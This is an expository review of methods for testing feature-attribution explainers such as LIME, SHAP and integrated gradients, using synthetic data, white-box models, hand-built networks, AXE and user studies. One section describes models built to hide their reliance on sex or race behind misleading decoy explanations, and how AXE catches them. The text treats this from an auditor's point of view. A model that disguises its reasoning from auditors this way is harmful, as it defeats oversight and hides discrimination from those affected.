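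Such differences have at least two likely sources. First, the network classified all its training inputs correctly, although Katakam estimates that noise in the labels limits accuracy on new data to about 85% for the sparse and interaction tables. The network must therefore have memorised many labels that the rule could not predict, and it may well have used the noise features to memorise them. Second, adding the same function of the inputs to the scores of all three classes changes the derivatives of the scores but leaves every prediction the same. So even a network that predicted the classes perfectly could have derivatives that differ from the key.

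Katakam scores only inputs that the network classifies correctly, because the network may have used other features when it was wrong. This is sensible, but the network may also have used other features when it was right. AGOP-IxG may come closest to the answer key partly because it smooths out peculiarities of the network, which would make its explanations more accurate about the data but not about the model.

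The ranking also may not carry over to real data. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, warn that synthetic tables lack the complicated distributions and interactions of many real ones, so an explainer that fails on synthetic data will not necessarily fail on real data. Katakam also ran ROAR, the test that removes features and retrains the model, on real data about incomes and credit card defaults. The five explainers' results differed by no more than 0.01 on either dataset, and AGOP-IxG came last on the income data, though ROAR does not evaluate individual attributions.

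## Can a known answer be taken from a model that is already understood?

When researchers invent the training data, they know the rule behind the labels, but the network may have learned a different one. Testing explainers on a model that people can read, such as a linear regression, is more direct because the correct scores come from the model itself. Researchers can also train such a model on real records of patients or borrowers. They still have to decide which of its numbers to treat as the correct scores, and two research groups have chosen differently for the same kind of regression.

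### Weights, or weights times values

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and turns the sum into a probability. Agarwal and colleagues treated the weights as the correct attribution for every input. Using data on home equity loans and on incomes, they measured the rank correlation between the weights and each explainer's scores, averaged over 1,000 test inputs.

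| Explainer | Home equity loans | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.876 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.319 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.291 | 0.215 |

The plain gradient was bound to do well. The derivative of the probability with respect to a feature is that feature's weight times a factor shared by all features, so it ranks the features in the same order as the weights. Integrated gradients should not have matched, because its formula multiplies the average gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, it would rank the features exactly as gradient-times-input does. Its perfect result suggests that the software left out the multiplication by distance.

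SHAP uses the average as its baseline, so the importances it assigns depend on each person's values as well as on the weights. Its low scores therefore don't show that it made mistakes.

Rahnama et al. and Rawal et al. both object that this answer key is the same for every input, as are some of the answer keys for synthetic data.

As an alternative, Rahnama and colleagues propose multiplying each weight by the feature's value. In a linear regression, these products and the constant add up to the output. A logistic regression outputs a probability, which is not a sum of this kind, but we can get one by taking the log odds. Let $z = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j$. The model's probabilities for the two classes are

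$$P(1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad P(0 \mid x) = \frac{e^{-z}}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing the first by the second gives $e^z$, and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \frac{P(1 \mid x)}{P(0 \mid x)} = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j.$$

The score of feature $j$ is then $w_j x_j$. Suppose the constant is −0.5 and the weights are 1 for glucose and 0.5 for BMI, both measured in standard deviations from the average. A patient with glucose 2 above average and BMI 1 below gets scores of 2 and −0.5. Adding these to the constant gives log odds of 1, or a probability of 0.73.

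The same approach works for Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent and normally distributed within each class. Its log odds are a constant plus one term per feature, and each term is the logarithm of how many times more likely the feature's value is in one class than in the other.

### Forty datasets

Rahnama and colleagues used these scores to test LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance on 40 tabular datasets. Local permutation importance replaces a feature's value with the values it takes elsewhere in the data, one after another, and averages the changes in the output. They trained linear regressions on 20 of the datasets, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers on the other 20. For the classifiers, they had each explainer explain the log odds, so that its scores and the model's referred to the same quantity. They then calculated the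 rank correlation between the two, ignoring plus and minus signs. These are the averages:

| Model | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama and colleagues expected an accurate explainer to average above about 0.7, and certainly not below 0.5. LIME and SHAP met this standard for linear regression but fell far short on the classifiers. The researchers conclude that nobody should trust either method for high-stakes classification.

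The drop from linear to logistic regression is strange because logistic regression is also linear on the log-odds scale, so an explainer that can handle one should handle the other. The explainers in Rahnama and colleagues' experiment were fitting the log odds, and the decision boundary of a two-class logistic regression is linear too. These facts don't fit the explanations Rahnama and colleagues suggest, which are that LIME and SHAP suffer from fitting straight lines to probabilities or that logistic regressions have more complicated decision boundaries.

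### Where is zero?

The answer key is one likely cause, because multiplying a weight by a value amounts to comparing the input with zero, and the position of zero is often arbitrary. Suppose a model predicts ice cream sales as 2 times the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 10 °C, the temperature gets a score of 20. If we rewrite the model in Fahrenheit, the weight becomes 1.11 and the value 50, so the score is 55.6, and a constant of −35.6 keeps the prediction at 20. The score changes because zero is a different temperature on each scale.

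A difference in baseline can also make an exact SHAP attribution look wrong. Suppose the model is $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, the input is $(3, 4)$, and the features have averages of 3 and 0. The key gives $(6, 4)$, so the first feature appears more important. The exact Shapley values are $(0, 4)$, because the first feature is at its average and so doesn't move the prediction away from the average prediction. Both attributions are correct, but the key uses a baseline of zero and SHAP uses the feature averages.

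The key's scores match the exact Shapley values when every feature has an average of zero. Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numerical features, so those average zero, but they turned categorical features into columns of zeros and ones. Suppose half of a bank's applicants rent their homes, so the column for renting averages 0.5, and its weight is 2. The key gives renters a score of 2 and everyone else 0, while the exact Shapley values are 1 and −1.

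We can see whether this matters by separating the six classification datasets with only numerical features from the 14 with some categorical ones. From the published results, the average correlations are:

| Model and datasets | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, numerical only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression, some categorical | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
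| Naive Bayes, numerical only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Naive Bayes, some categorical | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, tested the same explainers on the same 20 classification datasets. For logistic regression, its permutation importance results on the six numerical datasets are identical to the later ones, but the average on the other 14 was 0.48 in the earlier version and 0.03 in the later one. The formula for permutation importance did not change, so the difference probably comes from how the two versions handled the categorical columns.

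Categorical features cannot be the whole explanation. In an experiment with artificial data, Rahnama and colleagues turned more and more of 40 numerical features into categorical ones, and the accuracy of LIME and SHAP on logistic regression fell only slightly. On Spambase, a junk email dataset whose 58 features are all numerical, SHAP had a correlation of 0.223, while LIME had 0.856. One possible cause is an option in the SHAP software that drops weak features. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, switched this option off because it would have removed far too many features. But SHAP did well on the breast cancer data, which has 30 features, so this explanation is only a guess.

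Local permutation importance provides a useful test of the experiment itself, because we can work out what it should return. If $f$ is linear, replacing $x_j$ with every value in its column changes the output on average by

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_j \bigl( x_j^{(k)} - x_j \bigr) = -w_j (x_j - \bar{x}_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the column's average. For standardised features, this average is zero and the result is $-w_j x_j$, the same size as the score in the key. The rank correlation should therefore be 1, or very nearly 1. It was 0.778 for logistic regression on the Banknote data, which has four numerical features, and −0.105 for linear regression on a dataset about earthquakes.

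The formula for permutation importance can't explain these results. The data preparation or the software must differ from the published description, and that difference may have affected LIME and SHAP too. Until someone finds it, we shouldn't treat the low correlations as error rates for these explainers.

The position of zero had some influence on the results. Rahnama and colleagues repeated the logistic regression experiment after rescaling each numerical feature to run from 0 to 1, so that zero was the lowest value instead of the average. The models were about as accurate as before, but the correlation fell from 0.237 to 0.067 for permutation importance and from 0.258 to 0.165 for LIME. For SHAP, it rose slightly to 0.239.

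For naive Bayes, standardising the features doesn't solve the problem. Suppose glucose readings average 140 in patients with diabetes and 110 in the others, with a standard deviation of 30 in both groups. A reading of 154 gets a score of

$$\frac{(154 - 110)^2 - (154 - 140)^2}{2 \times 30^2} = 0.97.$$

The score is zero at 125, where a reading is equally likely in both groups. If a third of the patients have diabetes, the average reading is 120 and the average score is −0.17, so the exact Shapley value is 1.13. The key and SHAP use different reference points whenever the average score is not zero, even if all the features are numerical.

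### How close is close enough?

Even when the true scores are agreed on, the choice of similarity measure can change which explainer is judged more accurate. Suppose the true scores are $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. One explainer returns $(0.34, 0.33, 0.32)$, which has the right order but makes the features look almost equally important. Another returns $(0.5, 0.2, 0.3)$, which gets the first score exactly right but swaps the other two.

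| Measure | (0.34, 0.33, 0.32) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Cosine similarity (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The first attribution scores better on rank correlation, and the second scores better on the other two measures. The two are equally good for someone who only wants to know which feature to look at first.

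In the study of 40 datasets, the top explainer depended on the similarity measure. On logistic regression, LIME came first by rank correlation (0.258), permutation importance by cosine similarity (0.253) and SHAP by a measure based on Euclidean distance (0.503). Rahnama and colleagues prefer rank correlation for tabular data, partly because it lets them compare explainers whose scores have different scales.

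Rank correlation has disadvantages too, such as ignoring how far apart the scores are. Rawal and colleagues point out that if the true scores are 0.7 and 0.3, any attribution with two positive scores in the right order gets a perfect correlation, whether the scores are nearly equal or one is a hundred times the other.

Rank correlation also gives unimportant features as much weight as important ones. Suppose two features out of ten account for almost all of the prediction. An explainer ranks these two correctly but puts the other eight, whose true scores are near zero, in reverse order. Its rank correlation is −0.02, although most users would be very satisfied with the explanation. If it ranks the eight at random, the correlation averages about 0.49, which is still below the minimum that Rahnama and colleagues expected. They acknowledge that many unimportant features can lower the results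 for every explainer. Categorical data may be especially prone to this, since one feature with ten categories becomes ten columns, nine of which are zero for any given person.

### Additive models with interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer extended the comparison from linear models to sums of curved terms, some of which combine several features. SHAP returns each term minus its average, so they added the average back before comparing SHAP's scores with the model's. For LIME, they multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value.

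LIME and SHAP don't score interactions separately. If the model contains the term $x_1 x_2$, Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add up the explainer's scores for the two features and compare the total with the term. This avoids deciding how to split the interaction, but makes the test more lenient. At $(2, 3)$ the term is 6, so scores of 3 and 3 would match it, and so would 100 and −94. Carmichael and Scheirer also report how well the groups match, because an explainer could get a perfect but worthless result if all the features ended up in one group.

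They tested five explainers on two kinds of additive model, one built from smooth curves fitted to the data and the other a sum of small neural networks, each of which takes only some of the features as input. The table shows the average cosine distance between the explanations and the model's own terms for two of the explainers, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Data | Type of model | LIME | SHAP |
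|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS (new arrests) | Curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS (new arrests) | Neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home equity loans | Curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home equity loans | Neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 |

Theory predicts SHAP's success on additive models, and this result confirms that Kernel SHAP can estimate the exact scores well. An error in SHAP therefore seems even less likely to explain its average of 0.212 on logistic regression.

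The correction may have made SHAP look slightly better than it was. Suppose a model's two terms average 100 and 50, and for one person they are 101 and 52. SHAP should return $(1, 2)$. If it returned $(-1, -2)$ instead, adding the averages would give $(99, 48)$, and the cosine distance from $(101, 52)$ would be only 0.0003. Euclidean distance doesn't have this problem, and SHAP also came first by that measure in the experiments on artificial models.

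LIME's errors come at least partly from how contributions are defined. If a term is $x^2$ and the input is 3, the term contributes 9. A straight line fitted closely around 3 has a slope of about 6, and multiplying this by 3 gives about 18. The line's constant of about −9 makes up the difference, but the comparison ignores it. LIME's score would therefore be about twice the key's even though its slope is correct.

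Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 artificial formulas with up to 1,024 features. All five explainers did worse on formulas with more features and more complicated interactions, although SHAP remained the best. The comparison was uneven because LIME could explain only 39% of the formulas, while SHAP could explain 91%. LIME seemed to improve with more features because the large formulas it could handle were the simpler ones.

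### Networks with weights set by hand

Additive models are much simpler than most neural networks. To get closer to real networks without losing the known answer, some researchers set a network's parameters by hand instead of training them. Hao (2020) did this in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*. LSTMs are networks that read a text one symbol at a time and keep a memory of what they have read.

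The simplest of Hao's four networks decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its memory holds a counter that goes up for each a and down for each b. A good attribution should therefore give the two letters scores of similar size and opposite sign, as integrated gradients and gradient-times-input did. The plain gradient gave every letter a score of zero. The network receives each letter as two numbers, one for "a" and one for "b", and the derivatives with respect to these numbers are equal and opposite. The derivatives were correct, but they cancelled out when Hao added them together to get one score per letter.

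In another task, the network has to find an "a" followed at some point by a "b", or one of three similar pairs. Hao built two networks that solve it perfectly. One counts letters and pairs. The other tracks its current state and rewrites its memory at every step. For the string "acb", integrated gradients, gradient-times-input and occlusion (which replaces one letter at a time with zeros) credited the "a" and the "b" in the counting network. In the state-based network, the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and layer-wise relevance propagation credited only the last letter.

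Hao then repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter from each of 100 strings until no pair was left. In this task, any string is a valid input, so the removals don't create the unnatural texts that usually complicate such tests. The table shows the average percentage of each string that had to be removed, so lower is better.

| Explainer | Counting network | State-based network |
|---|---|---|
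| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient-times-input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible order | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients scored close to the best possible result on one network and hardly better than chance on the other, although the two networks classify every string the same way. Testing it only on the counting network would have been badly misleading about the other. Hao concludes that because we don't know which kind of calculation a trained network uses, we can't tell whether a given explainer suits it.

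Some of the failures again depend on what we mean by importance. In "aacb", Hao expects both a's to get credit, but occlusion gives each a zero in the counting network. As with the two smoke detectors, zero is the right answer if we want to know the effect of removing only one a.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built a network for images. They first showed why training was not good enough. On artificial pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge, a trained network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre. They therefore set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand, so that it counts the pixels of each of several colours and picks the most common one. To detect a colour, the network computes

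$$C = \max\bigl(0, \; I_R + I_G + I_B - 2\bigr),$$

where $I_R$, $I_G$ and $I_B$ are each 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value is exactly right and 0 if it is another whole number. $C$ is 1 only if all three match. Every pixel in the coloured patches therefore matters equally, and the background doesn't matter at all.

An explainer passed if its F1 score for agreement with this answer was at least 0.5. Deep SHAP passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored plus and minus signs, but failed when it also had to distinguish pixels that raised the output from pixels that lowered it. LIME failed with one program for dividing the picture into segments and passed with two others.

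Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the pictures' dark grey background as the baseline. The improvement is partly automatic, because every background pixel then equals the baseline and must score zero. Zhang and colleagues call this the true baseline, a natural choice here because the designers know which colour means "nothing". But Zhang and colleagues also made a version of the network that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do. If black is one of those colours, turning the background black changes the output, and an attribution with a black baseline should show that change.

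They also used this version to check three removal tests. They ranked the explainers by the known answer and by each test, then calculated the rank correlation between the known-answer ranking and each test's ranking. For insertion, a test that puts pixels back in order of importance, the correlation was 0.42 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the one that reacted to unfamiliar colours. For the other two tests, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47 and from 0.81 to 0.65. Because only the reaction to unfamiliar colours changed, this is unusually direct evidence that off-distribution inputs can make a removal test less reliable.

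Rahnama and colleagues also found that removal tests sometimes disagreed with the known answer. For logistic regression on the breast cancer data, permutation importance got 73.3 in a test that removed high-scoring features, far better than LIME's 23.8 and SHAP's 13.7. But it had the lowest rank correlation with the model's own scores, although all three methods were above 0.8.

Neither Hao nor Zhang and colleagues tested transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Compilers such as Tracr can turn a short program into the weights of a transformer, so a transformer's mechanism can also be known. But we could not determine how to divide the credit among the letters in "aacb" from a program that looks for an a followed by a b, just as we could not from Hao's counting network.

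### From understood models to black boxes

An explainer's success on a simple model is weak evidence that it will work on a complicated one. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear model, so linear models are the easiest for it to match. The plain gradient ranks the features of a logistic regression perfectly if the weights are taken as the correct answer, but it gives zero importance to the only feature in a one-input network wherever the network's output has flattened out. Rahnama and colleagues accept this limitation, and recommend their method only as a first check that an explainer should pass before anyone tries it on harder models.

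They, like Carmichael and Scheirer, are more confident that failure carries over, arguing that if an explainer can't handle a simple additive model, we should not expect it to do well on a black box. Carmichael and Scheirer's own results show that this isn't always true. On the home equity data, LIME's error was 0.949 for the smooth curves and 0.193 for the sums of neural networks, which most people would consider harder to understand. An explainer can have trouble with a particular kind of model for reasons unrelated to how complicated the model is.

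Zhang and colleagues state precisely what a failure proves. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, such as all image networks of a certain type, and let $M(f)$ measure how faithful an explainer is on the model $f$. The explainer is faithful for the whole class at level $\gamma$ if

$$M(f) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

One model with a lower score is enough to refute this claim, though no number of passes can prove it. The logic is sound, but few users need such a strong claim. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether the explainer works on its own network, and a failure on a network that counts coloured pixels may be only weak evidence about that.

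Hand-built networks can also be extreme in ways that trained ones are not. Layer-wise relevance propagation failed on Hao's counting task when a string began with equal numbers of a's and b's, because the counter returned almost exactly to zero and wiped out the scores. Hao varied how sharply the network's internal switches open and close. The problem affected 22% of the test strings at one setting, where the network classified all of them correctly, and 99.8% at a much sharper setting. A trained network might never reach such settings, but Hao cites evidence that trained LSTMs do learn to count this way, so the failure may not be entirely artificial.

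Whether a failure carries over to black boxes therefore depends on its cause. If Kernel SHAP doesn't take enough samples to recover the scores for a linear model with 58 features, it will probably do no better on a neural network with 58 features, where interactions make the estimation harder. If LIME fails because the answer key multiplies each slope by the feature's value, the failure isn't evidence about how LIME performs on black boxes. The average correlations in the study of 40 datasets don't distinguish between these cases.

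Linear models are most useful for finding faults in software, because we can calculate exactly what an explainer should return. A hospital could train a logistic regression on the same records as its neural network and run SHAP on the log odds. Each feature's score should equal its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the feature's average in SHAP's reference data. A large mismatch would reveal a bug or a bad setting before anyone relied on the explanations. The test wouldn't show how well SHAP handles interactions between features, which the neural network probably has and the logistic regression doesn't.

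## What can be checked with no true answer to compare against?

A hospital can use a logistic regression to find bugs in its SHAP software, but it still has to judge the attributions for its neural network. It has the network's predictions for thousands of real patients but no correct attributions to compare against. Rawal and colleagues designed a measure called AXE for this situation. It grades an attribution by how well we can predict the model's output from the features that the attribution ranks highest.

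### Predicting the output from the top features

Rawal and colleagues start from three principles that they think any measure of attribution quality should satisfy:

- **Local contextualisation.** The measure should not always favour the same attribution for every input. Comparing each attribution with the weights of a linear model violates this, because the weights never change.
- **Model relativism.** The measure should not always favour the same attribution when the model changes. Boxes that people draw around the object in a photograph violate this, because they are the same for every model.
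- **On-manifold evaluation.** The grade should not depend on what the model does with unrealistic inputs. (The manifold is the region where real data lie.) Most removal tests violate this.

AXE then works as follows for an input $x$:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest scores, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Drop all the other columns from the dataset.
3. Find the $k$ inputs in the dataset that are closest to $x$ in the remaining columns.
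4. Predict the model's output for $x$ from its outputs for these neighbours, and compare the result with the actual output.

An explainer's grade is the share of inputs for which the two agree. Each input has its own attribution, so the columns can differ from one input to the next. To avoid choosing $n$, one can repeat the procedure for every $n$ and use the area under the resulting curve.

AXE identifies the correct attribution on the four clusters where PGI, one of the two prediction-gap measures, had trouble. Each quadrant contains one cluster, and the model predicts 1 when $x_1$ is positive. For the point $(2, 2)$, an attribution that ranks $x_1$ first selects neighbours from the two clusters on the right, where the model always predicts 1, so AXE is about 1. An attribution that ranks $x_2$ first selects neighbours from the two upper clusters, where half the predictions are 1, so AXE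 is about 0.5. The correct attribution scored higher for every $k$ that Rawal and colleagues tried between 1 and 10,000. AXE also doesn't require choosing how much noise to add.

They also graded the four attributions for the diabetes patient, using the top four features and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. These grades appear to be the share of the five neighbours for whom the network also predicted diabetes, so the gap between SHAP and integrated gradients would be one neighbour.

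The patient's doctor can't learn from this result whether SHAP or LIME was right about the sign of BMI's score, because AXE uses the scores only to choose the columns. SHAP's attribution would still get 1.0 if we reversed the sign of every score. The sizes of the scores hardly matter either. With two features, $(0.99, 0.01)$ and $(0.51, 0.49)$ get the same grade for every $n$, even though Rawal and colleagues criticise rank correlation for much the same insensitivity.

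### Models built to mislead explainers

The main test of AXE used the ten cases in which a model's predictions depend on sex or race but the model produces misleading LIME or SHAP explanations. In all ten, AXE scored attributions that identified the protected feature higher than those that identified a harmless decoy. PGI had failed to do this in three cases, and PGU, the other prediction-gap measure, had failed in seven.

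The correct attributions scored between 0.955 and 1.000, and the decoys between 0.680 and 0.765. An auditor who suspected this kind of deception would be much better off with AXE than with either of the other measures.

It was also an easy case for AXE. On real inputs, these models' predictions depend only on the protected feature, so applicants chosen as neighbours by that feature nearly always get the same prediction. Most models use many features at once, and the attributions we have to choose between usually differ in subtler ways than which feature is ranked first.

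In a 2026 follow-up, Rawal and colleagues apply the same principles to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions. A bank might have ten equally accurate models and want to deploy one that doesn't rely on race. Model relativism here means that a measure should favour different attributions for two models in the set that work differently inside. On-manifold evaluation means that two models should get the same attribution if they use the same mechanism on real inputs and differ only on other inputs. The paper reports the same ten cases, since each misleading model forms a Rashomon set with the openly discriminatory model it imitates.

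These two requirements can conflict. AXE's only information about a model is its predictions for the dataset. If two models make the same predictions for everyone in the dataset, any attribution gets the same grade for both, however differently the models work. The follow-up says AXE can distinguish models that make different predictions, but the bank's problem is hardest when the predictions are the same.

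### When an unused feature predicts just as well

Suppose a database has the same measurement in two columns and the model uses only the first. The patients who are closest in the first column are also the closest in the second, so an attribution that gives all the credit to the second column gets the same grade as the correct one. For Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the true attribution consists of the features that influence the prediction, so by their standard the attribution to the second column is wrong.

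An auditor could face this problem with a lender's model that uses sex but ignores another input, a customer code that starts with 1 for men and 2 for women. An attribution that gives high importance to the code's first digit would pass AXE as easily as one that gives it to sex. AXE rejected the decoys in the ten cases because they predicted the model's decisions poorly, and a decoy that predicted them well would have passed.

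AXE can even score a wrong attribution above a correct one. Suppose a network receives weight, height and BMI, and predicts a high risk whenever weight divided by height squared is above 30. It calculates this ratio from weight and height and ignores the BMI column. With $n = 1$, an attribution that puts BMI first scores almost perfectly, because people with similar BMIs get the same prediction. One that correctly puts weight first scores lower, because the network predicts a high risk for a short person who weighs 90 kg but not for a tall person of the same weight.

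Rawal and colleagues could defend AXE with their on-manifold principle, which holds that an attribution should not depend on inputs that never occur. A model that uses the first column and a model that uses the second differ only on such inputs. On this view, it is a mistake to ask which column the model "really" used, and AXE correctly treats the two attributions as equally good.

This position is coherent, and it amounts to preferring attributions that are true to the data over ones that are true to the model. Its drawback is that which column the model uses can matter later. If the clinic stops filling in the first column next year, a model that uses it will break, but one that uses the second will not. Reading the weights today would show which model the clinic has.

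*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) takes a third view of duplicated features, that a reliable explainer should not arbitrarily favour one over the other. For a patient with a 4 in both columns, the only acceptable attribution would be $(2, 2)$, whereas AXE also accepts $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. So even people who agree that attributions should respect the data can disagree about which attributions are correct for this patient.

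### Testing one axiom at a time

We can also check an attribution for one property that any correct attribution must have, instead of grading the whole attribution. For example, the dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that can never affect the output. Even if a formula can be proven to satisfy an axiom, the software often only approximates the formula, so experiments are still useful. Testing the dummy axiom is difficult because we need a feature that we know the network ignores.

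Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, used the network itself to make such features. They kept the parameters of an image network fixed and adjusted the pixels of the input until the output behaved as they wanted. They began with an image $X$ of random noise and added a patch that raised the network's output for some class $a$. Then they added a second patch that raised the output for another class but left the output for $a$ alone. Let $X_1$ be the noise with the first patch, $X_2$ the noise with the second, and $X_{12}$ the noise with both. If $f_a$ is the output for class $a$, they adjusted the second patch to make

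$$\bigl(f_a(X_{12}) - f_a(X_1)\bigr)^2 + \bigl(f_a(X_2) - f_a(X)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible. When this is zero, the second patch makes no difference to class $a$, whether or not the first patch is present. An attribution for $a$ should therefore give it nothing.

They made 1,000 such images, and used similar methods for other properties. In one test, each of two patches supported a different class, and the attribution was supposed to move from one patch to the other when the class changed. In another, either patch alone produced the same output as both together, like the two smoke detectors, and the attribution was supposed to credit both. These are the results for seven of the nine explainers they tested:

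| Explainer | Credit to the irrelevant patch (lower is better) | Overlap between attributions for two classes (lower is better) | Correlation between two interchangeable patches (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | −0.680 |
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | −0.223 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.212 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.703 |
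| Plain gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.310 |
| Deep SHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.221 |

Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. IBA adds noise to the network's internal signals and keeps only what is necessary for the prediction.

These tests have an advantage over synthetic training data because they don't depend on what the network learned. Khakzar and colleagues used an ordinary network trained on ImageNet photographs and measured its response to each patch directly. They could also learn something without knowing any pixel's true score.

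The first column is still hard to interpret, because correct software could produce the 0.534 even though integrated gradients provably satisfies the dummy axiom. The axiom covers only features that can *never* affect the output, and the experimenters ensured only that adding or removing the whole patch changed nothing. Suppose the output contains the term $p - q$, where $p$ and $q$ are two pixels in the patch that both go from 0 to 1. The patch as a whole has no effect, but the correct scores are 1 for $p$ and −1 for $q$. If the measure ignores signs, as many saliency maps do, a correct attribution will seem to give the patch a lot of credit. The baseline could also matter, because the experimenters made the patch irrelevant relative to the noise, but it may well be relevant relative to a black image.

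The measure is not entirely clear either. Khakzar and colleagues describe it as the irrelevant patch's share of the total attribution, but Deep SHAP's result is 1.03. A result above 1 is possible only if some scores are negative or if the measure is something else, such as the ratio of one patch's attribution to the other's.

The last column shows why one axiom is rarely enough. Guided Backpropagation comes out best at crediting both interchangeable patches, but it also credits patches that don't matter. Khakzar and colleagues warn that it may simply be highlighting everything. Extremal perturbation does worst because it looks for the smallest region that is sufficient, and one patch is sufficient. (A correlation is also a strange way to check for equal credit. If one patch always got ten times as much as the other, the correlation would be a perfect 1.)

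Under the principles of Rawal and colleagues, this test would not count, because an image of random noise with two artificial patches is very unlike real data. That seems too strict. The network still computes an output for such an image, and an explainer meant to describe that computation should describe it correctly. But an explainer that fails on patches in noise might do better on photographs, so the test is more useful for deciding which explainers to examine further than for rejecting them.

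### Do more correct attributions help people?

Rawal and colleagues based AXE on user studies that found good explanations help people predict what a model will do. In effect, AXE replaces the person with a nearest-neighbour algorithm. Researchers can also run the test with people, but until recently nobody had done so while controlling how correct the attributions were.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve was a random wiggle of 200 points, and somewhere in it the experimenters had added a 30-point-wide peak for class A or valley for class B. The wiggle had its own peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily find the added one by looking. A heatmap over the curve showed which part the AI had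 used.

For one group, the heatmap covered exactly the right region. For the other three, the experimenters shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the right region. The experimenters' own rule, not a real AI, decided the class, so they knew the correct answer and could set the error exactly. Each participant predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback, and then of 20 more without it. Guessing would be right half the time.

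| Overlap with the correct region | Average accuracy without feedback | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017.

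Baer and colleagues found no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%, and take this as a sign of a threshold below which further errors no longer matter. A simpler explanation fits the data equally well: accuracy declines steadily and stops at chance. People in the 70% group were already close to guessing, and their accuracy could fall by only 0.044 before it reached chance. The statistical test ruled out a loss of 0.10 or more, but a loss of that size would have put them below chance. Where accuracy still had room to fall, it fell by similar amounts at each step, 0.066 and then 0.081.

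Even perfect heatmaps did not help everyone. In the group that saw them (the 100% group), 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, and many of the others scored near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the pattern, while nine named a wrong one, such as the overall trend, and two named none. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group.

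The study had no group without heatmaps, so we don't know whether a heatmap that is 55% correct is better or worse than none. It also tested only one kind of error, a sideways shift, and real attributions can be wrong in many other ways. Baer and colleagues review earlier studies with photographs, in which the usual measures of correctness had no clear relation to how well people did. People could often see the answer in the photographs for themselves, but they couldn't in the curves, so the new study gives better evidence that correctness can matter.

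Even so, usefulness is a poor test of faithfulness. More than half of the people with perfect heatmaps didn't reach 80%, so a completely faithful attribution can fail to help. An unfaithful one can help a great deal. Suppose the heatmap marked a random spot in the left half of the curve for class A and in the right half for class B. Participants would soon predict every curve correctly without learning anything about peaks and valleys. Baer and colleagues avoided this by placing the peaks and valleys at random, but in most user studies nobody knows whether an explainer reveals the class through where it places its marks. AXE also fails to separate usefulness from faithfulness, because an attribution that names the unused copy of a column is just as useful for predicting the model as one that names the copy the model uses.

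### What a group of recipients can check together

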